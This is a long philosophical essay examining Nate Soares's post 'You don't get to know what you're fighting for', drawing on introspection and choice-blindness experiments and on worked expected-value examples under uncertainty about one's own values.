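# Nate Soares's "You don't get to know what you're fighting for": acting without full knowledge of your own values

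## The post and its argument

"You don't get to know what you're fighting for" is a short essay that Nate Soares published on 17 May 2015 in his blog series Replacing Guilt. He argues that nobody can yet say exactly what they value, that people who think they can are probably wrong, and that this need not stop anyone from acting. Values here are the things a person cares about for their own sake rather than as a means to something else.

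Soares came to the subject from software and AI research. In *Introductions* (2015), he recounted that he had left Google for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems safe, and had been a research fellow there for a little over a year. Eleven days before the essay appeared, MIRI's departing executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015) that Soares would succeed him.

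Soares wrote the series *Replacing guilt* under his forum name (So8res, 2015) for people who motivate themselves with guilt or shame. He called this unhealthy and inefficient, and said it was especially common in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. He first addressed "listless guilt", a vague guilt about not doing anything that matters, which isn't tied to any particular failure and can follow a day of video games. He found it mostly in people who had convinced themselves that nothing matters or that altruism does not exist. His remedy was to find something worth fighting for, which makes the guilt specific. He thought specific guilt was easier to replace, though it hurts more.

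The essay is the fifth and last in the part on listless guilt in *Replacing Guilt*, the collected series Soares posted in 2022. The next part is called "Drop your obligations". The essay fits there because someone who has followed the advice so far may seize on a cause or a creed and assume they have settled what they value. Soares wants them to keep working for their cause without being certain about what they value.

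Soares starts with his own case. He is fighting to prevent human extinction and to end unwanted death, but he calls these negative motivations, meaning goals of preventing or ending something bad. He cannot say what he is fighting for.

Soares's thesis is narrower than his title suggests. He claims that no one has an exact description of their values yet. He writes that values are not unknowable, and that humanity will probably map them if it survives long enough. He also thinks people already have plenty of evidence about their values. He knows, for example, that he prefers pleasure to pain and joy to sadness, most of the time. So he doesn't object to someone saying "roughly, I want people to live well". At one point he goes further and says that anyone who claims exact knowledge either believes a falsehood or has something to sell. His arguments don't support that, and show at most that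 such a claim is improbable.

The thesis may also be trivially true, because nobody can describe anything about themselves exactly if the standard of exactness is high enough. The claim matters only if the missing detail would sometimes change what a person chooses.

### Goals that change under examination

A reader's comment prompted the essay. Soares had written earlier that reasoning well has little to do with what one is reasoning towards. The commenter called this a white lie, since people who reason about how to reach a goal often find that the goal changes or disappears. Someone who asks how best to serve God may lose their faith. Someone who asks how to make a relationship happy may conclude that they should leave it, and someone who sets out to lift a neighborhood out of poverty may end up trying to earn as much money as possible in order to donate it. Soares agrees, and suggests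 that a utilitarian who sets out to do the most good may likewise discover that utilitarianism is incoherent. He suspects that something like this is inevitable at humanity's current stage of philosophical development.

In two of the commenter's cases, the person learns nothing new about what they care about for its own sake. The person who turns to earning money still wants to relieve poverty and has found a different means. The unhappy partner presumably wanted the relationship for the sake of happiness or love, and still wants those after it ends.

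Loss of faith is the better example. Soares imagines a theist who realizes, on reflection, that they would want humanity to flourish even without a divine command. If they had wanted this all along, they had misdescribed their own values, as Soares's argument requires. But perhaps the theist really did care about God's will above everything else, knew this at the time, and later came to value something different. The essay doesn't distinguish these possibilities, which can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Only the first is evidence that people are wrong about their current values, though the second is a reason not to expect those values to last.

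### The utilitarian and the sandwich

Soares next takes up people who think they have an exact answer. His example is total hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain. He says utilitarians are only an example, and that his point also applies to theists, deontologists (who base ethics on duties) and everybody else who thinks they know. The label sounds precise but leaves questions open. He asks what counts as a mind, what counts as a preference and whose interpretation to use when reading preferences off a brain, whether there is an obligation to create people who do not exist, and whether a mind matters more if two copies of it run side by side.

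A utilitarian of this type can answer some of these questions at once. The questions about preferences apply to a different theory, on which the good consists in people getting what they want, whereas a hedonic utilitarian counts pleasure and pain. A total utilitarian also has an answer, at least in principle, to the question about creating people, because an extra happy life raises the sum. And ignorance about which creatures feel pleasure seems to be ignorance about the world rather than about values. A collector can know that she wants first editions without knowing which books in a shop are first editions.

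The question about copies is harder to dismiss, because even if we knew every physical fact about two identical computations of one happy mind, we would still have to decide whether they count as one quantity of happiness or two. Soares expects the answers to such questions to depend on what we value. If so, someone who says they are fighting for "total hedonic utility" has not fully specified their goal. He grants that some people have picked definitions and accepted whatever follows, even caring a little about the preferences of rocks, but he argues that they may still be wrong about what they care about.

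Soares illustrates this with a story about an old friend who eats a sandwich that unexpectedly alters their preferences, so that all they want is to stare at a white wall undisturbed. He asks whether you owe it to the friend to find a wall and keep people away, and whether you would press a button that restored them to the moment before the sandwich. Soares would press it, out of loyalty to the person and the shared history as well as to the mind in front of him. But he cannot say where that loyalty stops. He does not know whether he must also "save" people who have always wanted only direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centers, or whether he owes anything to the values a person held as a teenager.

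Soares never says how the friend feels, so the case as he tells it does not yet challenge hedonic utilitarianism. If staring at the wall is merely tolerable, a hedonic utilitarian would press the button too. The conflict appears only if the friend is happier at the wall than before, and if this outweighs the loss to everyone who misses them. In that case, the utilitarian can accept the odd conclusion that we should leave the friend alone and treat the urge to press the button as a bias. Loyalty to people as we have known them is a useful habit in ordinary life, where a sudden change of personality usually means that something has gone wrong. On this view, the habit misleads us here because the case is designed to exclude that possibility.

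This is a good defense of utilitarianism as a theory of what one ought to do, but a weaker defense of the claim Soares attacks, which is about what a person actually cares about. Someone who has to override a strong wish to have their friend back has found a wish that their theory leaves out. The utilitarian may answer that a strong urge need not be a value. People who panic at harmless spiders do not, on reflection, think that distance from spiders is worth having for its own sake. That is a fair reply, but the utilitarian must then separate urges from values case by case, and Soares offers no test for doing so either.

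Suppose the story were reversed, so that the friend had always wanted only to stare at the wall, and the sandwich gave them an ordinary appetite for company and work. Someone moved purely by loyalty to the earlier person would press the button and send them back to the wall. Many who would press it in the original story would hesitate here, which suggests that they were responding at least partly to how poor a life of staring at a wall is. This supports Soares's argument, because a person can be sure they want to press the button without being sure which of their values the wish expresses.

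In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) asked professional philosophers about a related case, the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give its user whatever experiences they liked. Asked whether they would enter it, 76.9% said no and 13.3% said yes. This fits badly with the idea that people care only about how their own lives feel. It is weaker evidence against utilitarianism, since a utilitarian might stay out to help people outside.

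The post's argument relies on imaginary cases, which one reader of the series thought was a mistake. The reader's essay, *Thoughts on The Replacing Guilt Series*, discusses a story from an earlier post, but the objection applies here too. In the story, a psychologist offers you a dollar for permission to shoot your dog. Afterwards you will forget the deal, and everyone, including you, will perceive the dog exactly as if it were alive. Soares reports that most people refuse, and infers that people care about more than their own experience. The reader replies that such a complete deception would require a machine able to rewrite reality. If nothing important changes, the reader argues, one should take the dollar, and the feeling that one shouldn't is a delusion. Refusing makes sense only as a rule of thumb or because one doesn't trust the psychologist. More generally, the reader considers thought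 experiments tiny, crude models of the world, and thinks that people who revise their beliefs because of them are learning from fake evidence. The reader recommends studying people instead to find out what they want.

A commenter under the same essay replied that the reader had missed the point, since one can want a person on an unreachable spaceship not to be tortured even though no signal from the ship will ever arrive. The reader conceded that this was coherent. The commenter added that what matters about the dog is whether anything is there to feel content when its tail wags. The reader then asked whether the commenter would care about an alien creature with no such inner experience. The commenter said most likely not, but admitted being too uncertain about their own preferences to rule out being wrong.

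The reader is right that far-fetched cases are poor guides to what someone would actually do, because intuitions come from ordinary life and nobody has practice with perfect illusions. But the objection is weaker against the sandwich example. Families of people with dementia or brain injuries do have to choose between what a changed person wants now and what the earlier person would have wanted, and many don't know which they care about more. The objection also supports Soares's main premise that people can be wrong about what they care about, since it says that a vivid feeling about a dog can mislead them about this.

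### Facts about whom?

That premise has two parts. Soares holds that there is no objective morality, because mattering is a property of a person and not of the universe. He also holds that a person's morality is not simply whatever they declare it to be, because what they care about is a fact about them, and they can be wrong about it.

Soares's illustration of the second half does not support it. He writes that a person can claim to think killing is acceptable and be lying, but a liar knows the truth, and Soares needs an example of sincere error. His remark that the mind is only part of the brain comes closer, since it suggests that people may not be able to discover everything that moves them by introspection. Experiments would be needed to find out whether this is true.

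Whether people can be ignorant of their own values also depends on what makes something one of their values. If my values are whatever I sincerely say they are, I can hardly be mistaken about them. If they are the pattern behind my choices, a patient observer might know them better than I do. If they are what I would endorse after learning and thinking as much as I possibly could, nobody alive fully knows their own values, because nobody has finished that process. Soares never says which he means. His confidence that people will eventually map their values fits the third reading best, but two equally careful courses of reflection might lead to different values. In that case, some of the questions he says we can't answer yet would have no answer.

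The first half of the premise is the more contentious. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone cares about, and anti-realism is its denial. Soares takes anti-realism for granted, asserting it in a few sentences. In the latest PhilPapers survey, which Bourget and Chalmers ran in late 2020, 62.1% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward realism, 26.1% accepted or leaned toward anti-realism, and 11.8% gave some other answer. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey. Bourget and Chalmers do not present such figures as evidence of which view is true, since it is unclear whether philosophy converges on the truth.

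Many of his first readers rejected it as well. A commenter on *Informal poll on moral realism among EAs at EAG Bay Area* reported that, in surveys of effective altruists, 50.9% of respondents were moral realists in 2015, the year of the essay, and 42.5% were in 2017. The conference poll, of about fifty people, found roughly two anti-realists for every realist, though the people who ran it warned against taking it too seriously.

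Much of the conclusion holds without the premise. A realist faces two questions, what is worth caring about and what they in fact care about, while Soares faces only the second. The answer to the second doesn't depend on whether the first has an answer, and any reason to distrust people's reports about themselves applies to realists and anti-realists alike. Realism doesn't make the first question easy either. Among the philosophers surveyed, 37.0% favored virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology and 30.6% consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, and some endorsed more than one. Some realists also expect that anyone who fully understood the moral truth would come to care about it, which gives them a separate reason to think their present values are provisional.

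A realist can resist the inference from untidy human motives to an untidy answer. Suppose that pleasure is the only good, and that this was true before humans existed. Then the messiness of human desires is no evidence about what is good, and a history that explains why people feel loyal to the friend before the sandwich is a reason to discount the feeling. If asked what she is fighting for, this realist can reply "the greatest sum of pleasure", meaning the aim she has adopted. Soares could answer only that adopting an aim is different from caring about it, and that in some hard case she may find she is unwilling to follow it. Her unwillingness would show something about her, but not that her aim was wrong.

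### A thousand shards of desire

Soares expects human values to be complicated because of how they arose. They came out of a long process that was tied to countless coincidences and did not aim at what it produced. For example, selection that favored eating well left people with a taste for salt and fat. He says it would be surprising if a short description covered the result. He calls human beings "a thousand shards of desire", a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), which Soares's essay links to.

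Yudkowsky gives the full argument. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more copies of an organism's genes, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. In principle, it could have produced creatures that wanted only fitness and worked out everything else, eating because they understood that food leads to offspring. But animal brains could not represent the idea of fitness, and no human had an explicit idea of it before the twentieth century. Instead, selection for fitness alone produced many separate wants, because animals evolved to get rewards from things that went along with reproduction in ancestral conditions, such as sweet and fatty food, sex, status and the company of children. An animal that likes the taste of fat doesn't need to know that fat stored in autumn will carry it through winter. When human ancestors became able to plan ahead, they used the ability to get more of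 what they already found rewarding. These things stayed rewarding even when they no longer went along with reproduction, which is why people use contraception and eat chocolate.

An obvious objection is that a complicated origin need not yield a complicated result. The heart has as long and accidental a history as any organ, yet "it pumps blood" still describes fairly what it does. This objection succeeds against the argument as Soares states it, which rests on coincidence and a tangled history, but it is much weaker against Yudkowsky's version, which describes a mechanism. Selection shaped the heart for one job, but it handled feeding, mating, child-rearing and rivalry through separate rewards. Each reward was good enough for its own problem, and nothing in the process required them to add up to a single goal.

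A brain can learn from a reward without coming to want the reward itself. This answers a hedonist who might still argue that, because all these rewards are forms of pleasure, our many wants are all means to pleasure. A parent who came to love a child through many small pleasures may still choose the child's welfare over any pleasure of their own. People's refusals to enter the experience machine also suggest that they want more than pleasure.

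Reflection might also simplify the values that evolution left complicated. A person can decide that their craving for status isn't part of what they stand for, and keep discarding values in this way until what remains is simple. Soares partly concedes this when he says that he does not entirely approve of what evolution made of him, but he adds that evolution also made the part of him that does the approving. That is a reason to doubt that reflection would leave him with one simple principle, though it doesn't show that it couldn't.

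The complexity of values does not by itself show that people do not know them. Native speakers follow thousands of grammatical rules they cannot write down, yet we would still say they know their language. Similarly, someone might reliably recognize what they care about in each situation without having a formula for it. This is consistent with the careful version of the thesis, in which Soares denies only that people can describe their values exactly. The evolutionary argument is therefore strongest against people who offer a formula and much weaker against those who trust their judgment case by case.

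Soares is also suspicious of claims to simple values because, he says, people have a strong and well-attested incentive to believe that their own values are simple. He does not say what the incentive is. Possible reasons are that a simple creed is easy to defend, marks its holder as a member of a group, and ends uncomfortable doubt. But a motive for believing something does not make it false, and people also have a motive to say that their values are too intricate to state, since nobody can then catch them failing to live up to those values. The incentive is a reason to give less weight to a person's confident report of simple values, but showing that the report is mistaken requires evidence about that person, such as a choice that the stated values cannot explain.

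## What experiments show about how well people know their own values

Soares cites no studies for his claim that people lack the introspective ability to know exactly what they care about. Introspection means learning about your own mind by looking inward, not by inferring from your behavior. Psychologists have tested it since the 1970s. They often set up a choice about which they know something the participant doesn't, then ask the participant to explain the choice.

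### Misreporting the causes of a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. In another study, 378 people judging four different nightgowns also favored those on the right.

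Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how they made them. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a file about someone applying to be a counselor. They varied facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings, while other people, who had not read the file, guessed what effect such facts would have. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), but the outsiders' guesses reached 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the readers' reports had a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects, and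 the outsiders did about equally badly.

This comparison used averages, which can hide what individuals know. If the spilled coffee put one reader off and charmed another, and both knew it, the two effects would cancel out and the comparison would miss that both readers were right. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

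A bigger problem for Soares's purposes is that the shoppers' mistake about what caused their choice doesn't show that they were wrong about what they valued. A shopper can fail to realize that she chose a pair because it was on the right and still be correct that she wants good stockings. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

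A 1973 experiment they describe, by Goethals and Reckman, comes closer to values. High school students gave their opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, groups of like-minded students discussed the subject with a student the researchers had recruited to argue persistently for the other side. Most of those who had favored busing ended up against it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing from the start, and nobody in the study reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

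Soares's theist may feel that they wanted humanity to flourish all along, but people who have just changed their minds can also feel that they always held their new view.

### Swapped photographs and reversed answers

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After the person pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the photographs down and slid across the hidden card, which showed the face the person had rejected. The person picked it up and explained why they had chosen it.

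People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to at most 26%. People noticed somewhat more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but not when the two faces were less alike. The researchers called this failure choice blindness.

Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations must have been invented, because they cited a feature, such as dark hair, that the woman originally chosen did not have. Others must have come from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had picked her for her smile. So at least some people could still give a real reason for their choice, though they had not noticed that it did not fit the picture in front of them.

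In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. Other researchers have also replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014).

Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so we learn little about their values when they miss a swapped photograph. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) applied the same idea to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated issues then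 in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, uncovering statements that said the opposite. Participants then turned back, read some of their answers aloud and explained them. Two of those answers were now next to reversed statements, so someone who had agreed that the state should not read e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should.

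Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Three raters read transcripts without knowing the original answers, and by their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

People were more likely to catch a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general caught no more of the reversals than anyone else. Political activity seemed to help with current issues, since politically active participants who rated those issues caught more reversals than politically active participants who rated principles.

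One explanation is that people trust their own handwriting, don't expect a questionnaire to change, and mostly know what it is like to forget an answer. But forgetting doesn't explain why they argued so readily for the other side. Many of the statements set one good thing against another, such as privacy against safety, and a person who cares about both has arguments ready for either. If so, these participants knew roughly what mattered to them but hadn't settled how much each thing mattered when the two conflicted. This fits the careful version of Soares's thesis, in which people lack only an exact description of their values.

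Hall and colleagues resisted the objections that opinions so easily reversed were never real and that the scale failed to capture what people thought, because either objection would also discredit a great deal of ordinary survey research. They also suggested that some flexibility may be sensible, since a person might reasonably hesitate to hold extreme views about complicated conflicts.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people return to their old view after accepting a reversed opinion as their own. In two experiments, the first with 140 people, the researchers altered some of the participants' answers about political issues and later asked for the same opinions again. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own, and their opinions were still shifted toward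 the false answers a week later. The shift was larger among those asked to argue for the altered answer than among those who had only acknowledged it.

So when people look inward and find an opinion, an experimenter may have put it there a week earlier. But a week is a short time, and people can rate a political issue differently without changing how they live. Strandberg and colleagues noted that political opinions can be stable in everyday life and still flexible once people start arguing.

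### Evidence that people can look inward

Nisbett and Wilson had left open whether people would do better with coaching. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment with 30 management and engineering students, again swapping three choices for each person. After two of the swaps, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked why the student had chosen it. After the other, the experimenter left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over.

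The interviewer brought the student back to the moment of choosing and asked what happened first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided. She never asked "why", because Petitmengin and colleagues think this question invites justifications. Students described imagining how a woman would react if they said hello, or laying one remembered face over the other like tracing paper. They detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews, compared with 33% without them.

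The gain is large, especially since the interview gave students far more time to forget the face. But most of it came from students who said they had noticed something only later, in some cases after the experimenter had revealed the trick. Students spotted the swap when they turned over the photograph in 32% of the trials with an interview and 10% of those without. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false, although the researchers checked the recordings to make sure she had not hinted at what the chosen face looked like.

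The experiment is also better evidence that people can recover a forgotten choice than that they can discover the reasons for it. The interviewer repeatedly asked the students to picture the faces again, and Petitmengin and colleagues credit this for the higher detection rate. But someone can remember that the woman they chose wore earrings without knowing why they preferred her.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how well people know their reasons, in five studies with a total of 1,144 people. In the first two, each participant chose between 100 pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each feature.

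The researchers then estimated the same thing from the choices. In the standard model, a person gives each home a total value:

value = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 9 × score 9)

The score measures how good the home is on a feature, from 0 to 1, and the weight measures how much the person cares about that feature. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else 0. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 and 0.1, is worth 0.695 to them. A smaller home with a perfect kitchen, scoring 0.4 and 1, is worth 0.50, so they choose the large one. From 100 such choices, the researchers found the weights that best explained what each person did. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as judging homes by only one feature.

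People's reports matched these estimates well. The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in the other. It was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real movies and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

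Participants might have inferred their weights from remembering what they chose, rather than introspecting. So the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for movies. The participants therefore seem to have known something their choices alone didn't reveal. Morris and colleagues think this was probably introspection, though they allow that it could have been other private knowledge, such as memories of past decisions.

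Nisbett had found no such advantage over outsiders, but he and Bellows compared group averages, which could easily have hidden it, while Morris and colleagues measured each person separately. Nisbett and Wilson also looked mostly for influences that people had no reason to suspect, such as the position of a pair of stockings, whereas Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they chose and then asked about features that the researchers had listed in a table. People may know quite well how they weigh the considerations in front of them and still miss other influences on their choices. *People confabulate with high confidence* offers another way to reconcile the findings, linking confident false explanations to decisions that had only weak internal support.

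Even in this favorable setting, some people's reports were nearly perfect and others' were worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted whose reports would be accurate. This supports Soares's suspicion of people who are sure they know their own values.

### From choices to values

How to interpret these experiments depends on what makes something a person's value. The more natural reading is that many of the people in the park misdescribed their values in at least one of their two answers. On that reading, the survey provides examples of people who are sincerely wrong about what they care about, which Soares's example of the liar does not. If your values are instead whatever you sincerely say they are, many of these people reversed theirs within minutes without noticing.

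If your values are instead the pattern behind your choices, the best evidence comes from Morris and colleagues. Their results count against Soares's remark that humans don't yet have the introspective capabilities to know their values, because people have more of that ability than he suggests, at least when someone has already listed the considerations for them. But a correlation of 0.8 still leaves room for error, so the results don't refute his claim that nobody has an exact description of their values.

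The weights also cannot show whether people want something for its own sake or as a means to something else. Two renters may both care a great deal about size, one because she loves open space and the other because his mother is moving in. Both could report that weight perfectly without saying why they want the extra room.

None of these researchers tested whether people know their values in the sense of what they would endorse after learning and reflecting as much as they could. Their results also don't bear on whether morality is objective or whether evolution left human values too complicated for a short description. To test knowledge of deeper values, researchers would have to record what people say they care about and then follow them through decisions that require sacrifice, such as leaving a career or caring for a parent.

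## Acting on a best guess and revising it

People have to make decisions like these without waiting for the research, and in the practical half of his essay, Soares argues that they can. He cannot say exactly where he is going, but he can see "which direction the arrow points", and he thinks the world is in bad enough shape that knowing the direction is sufficient.

Soares is surest of his negative motivations, such as ending disease and preventing human extinction. These are safer guesses than a positive ideal because people who disagree about what makes a life good mostly agree that a painful illness makes it worse, so someone can treat the illness without knowing which of them is right. But a world built around one idea of the good might lack nearly everything that matters according to another. Soares adds that he doesn't need an exact description of his values "yet". As people solve the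 obvious problems, more of the remaining choices will depend on details of their values that they don't know.

### A worked example

Value uncertainty means being unsure which account of your values is correct, and one way to represent it is to give each account a probability. Take an example with invented numbers. You think you may care most about pleasure (probability 0.5), about relationships and achievements (0.3), or about the human story continuing (0.2). You can work on reducing the risk of extinction or on a project to create simulated minds that feel constant bliss and do nothing else. The options score as follows:

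| | Pleasure (0.5) | Relationships and achievements (0.3) | Human story (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| Create simulated bliss | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5.3 |

The expected score is each score multiplied by the probability of that account, added up:

Extinction risk: 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.9

Simulated bliss: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.3

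So you can start work on extinction risk without knowing which account is right. You would choose it even though the bliss project does better on the most likely account. Field discusses a similar case from Frank Jackson. A doctor knows that one of two drugs will cure a patient's skin complaint and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. A third drug will probably relieve the complaint without curing it. The doctor should prescribe the third drug, though she knows it isn't the best of the three.

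Reflecting before you start is worth at most 1 point on average here, because that is the value of learning for certain which account is right. There is a 0.5 chance that it is the pleasure account, in which case you would switch to the bliss project and gain 2 points. Otherwise you would change nothing. If the delay would lose you more than 1 point, it is better to start work.

### Survival as a goal

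Now suppose you might instead care above all about preventing suffering, and you expect that humanity, if it survives, will cause a great deal of it. On this fourth account, reducing extinction risk scores −20 and the bliss project scores 0. Give the account a probability of p and shrink the other three in proportion. The expected scores become:

Extinction risk: 7.9 × (1 − p) − 20p

Simulated bliss: 5.3 × (1 − p)

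The two options are equal when p is about 0.115, and above that the bliss project is better. When p is 0.1, working on extinction risk still leads by 5.11 to 4.77, but this small doubt nearly triples the value of learning for certain which account is right, to 2.9.

As Soares holds, uncertainty about values therefore often doesn't change what someone should do, but "keep humans around" isn't neutral between values. He says he is pretty sure that he wants humans or their descendants to be there, which is a statement about his own values. Someone who gives much weight to suffering can't adopt that goal as a safe default. Ending disease is closer to neutral, since relieving illness would count as good on all four accounts.

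The best argument for survival as a default is that it keeps other options open. An extinct species cannot study its values or correct its mistakes. But the argument holds only if the survivors would act on what they learned, and if the suffering in the meantime was not too great.

In his introduction to the series, Soares tells readers to take whichever action seems most likely to lead to a good future. He was probably speaking loosely, because that advice leaves out how bad the other futures might be. If a good future is one that scores at least 7, anyone who followed the advice literally would choose survival in this example even if they were 99% sure of the suffering account.

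### Comparing scores across accounts

The example assumes that a score of 8 on one account means as much as a score of 8 on another. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty dispute this because moral theories don't share a unit. A hedonist can compare two options by how much pleasure they produce, while a deontologist may only be able to rank them. Neither theory provides a way to weigh hours of pleasure against broken promises.

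The choice of scale can decide the outcome. With only the first three accounts, multiplying both scores on the pleasure account by four changes the expected scores to 19.9 for extinction risk and 20.3 for the bliss project, even though someone certain of that account would still make all the same choices. If every account is instead scored from 0 for its worse option to 1 for its better one, the two options tie at 0.5, and giving the suffering account any probability above zero puts the bliss project ahead.

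Accounts of one person's values may be easier to compare than rival moral theories, since she can ask herself how much of one thing she would give up for another. But her uncertainty about her values includes how much she cares about each thing.

The probabilities are guesses too. An online thread, *antimonyanthony's shortform*, includes two reactions to such guesses. The philosopher Hilary Greaves says that most of us feel we are making up arbitrary numbers, which is uncomfortable because the choice seems to affect what we end up doing. Soares agrees, but says that someone forced to choose should still pick the best number they can. In the example, his advice is easy to follow for someone confident that the suffering account has a probability below 0.05, but someone who can't tell 0.05 from 0.2 will have to choose with little help from the calculation.

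### How to revise a guess

Soares predicts that his readers' goals will shift as they learn about the world. The essay doesn't explain how to revise them well, but other posts in the series offer parts of a method.

In the post just before this one, Soares looks for conflicts between his feelings and the standards by which he judges them. He feels more for friends than for strangers, and he observes that most people find it easier to pity a mistreated dog than a mistreated man. Yet he disapproves of caring more about some people because of an accident of time and place. When he asks where these attitudes came from, his partiality looks to him like a leftover from tribal life, while his sense of fairness seems central to what he values. He sides with fairness and tells readers they may side with their feelings instead.

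Soares can't decide between the two attitudes by their origins, because he thinks evolution produced his sense of fairness too. He decides by noticing which he feels more loyal to, and says that he cares about everyone "in large part, by choice".

The same post describes a conversation that exposed friction a person had missed. A friend insisted that he cared only about people close to him, but he treated online privacy as a high priority. When Soares asked why, the friend said that he cared about the freedom of people in general. He then noticed the inconsistency and added that he cared about it only because it gave him a pleasant feeling. The question didn't show which of his answers was true.

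A later post suggests pretending to be a "new homunculus", a little person who has just arrived in your head and must work out what this body values and which of its plans still make sense. If the previous occupant bought a non-refundable ticket to Texas, the new one can decide whether to go without feeling bound by the money already spent. This is a good way to notice commitments that no longer serve a purpose. It is less reliable for finding values, because the newcomer can rely only on introspection and may find an opinion that someone else recently put there. The exercise also sets aside loyalty to the past, which was Soares's reason for wanting his friend back after the sandwich.

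Soares's general advice on uncertainty is to have "confidence all the way up". When he doubts a claim, he relies on his analysis. When he doubts the analysis, he relies on his way of reasoning, and beyond that on friends and safeguards that should eventually force him to notice a mistake. If those fail, he accepts that he will fail too. This lets a person act despite doubt, but it works better for facts than for values. Someone who misjudges a market will eventually run out of money, but they may never get such a clear sign that they have misjudged what they care about.

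He also recommends a kind of recklessness, which means committing fully to the best path you can see and changing your whole life as soon as a better one appears. As president of a student entrepreneurship club, he met level-headed programmers who could never commit fully to their ideas because they knew their odds were poor. He warns that some readers need more caution, especially anyone in a fragile state. The advice suits irreversible decisions much less well than it suits a start-up, which its founder can abandon. People who expect their values to shift have a particular reason to be careful with decisions they can't undo.

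All four methods depend heavily on what people notice about themselves. In *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests looking at what you forget. He remembers obscure arguments from philosophy articles but not the names of his children's friends' parents. He also cites Hannah Arendt's portrayal of Adolf Eichmann, who barely remembered his decisions about transporting Jews to their deaths but vividly recalled an evening by the fire with his superior Reinhard Heydrich.

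Schwitzgebel thinks one could map a person's values almost perfectly from what they remember and forget. That is too strong, because people also remember what frightens them and forget things they care about when they are tired. But a surprising lapse of memory is a good reason to question what someone values, and it is harder to fake than a statement of what they value. He also recommends asking people who know you well and will be frank about faults such as laziness.

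Schwitzgebel also distrusts conclusions that are too convenient. When he travels for work, he can persuade himself that the trip makes him a better philosopher, teacher and father. This might be true, but he suspects he is avoiding a choice between things he cares about. Anyone revising their values could be similarly suspicious of a revision that requires them to give up nothing.

### Discovering values or making them

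Soares writes as if our values are already there to be discovered. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. He had treated this view as roughly his best guess, but he doubts that it gives a single authoritative answer.

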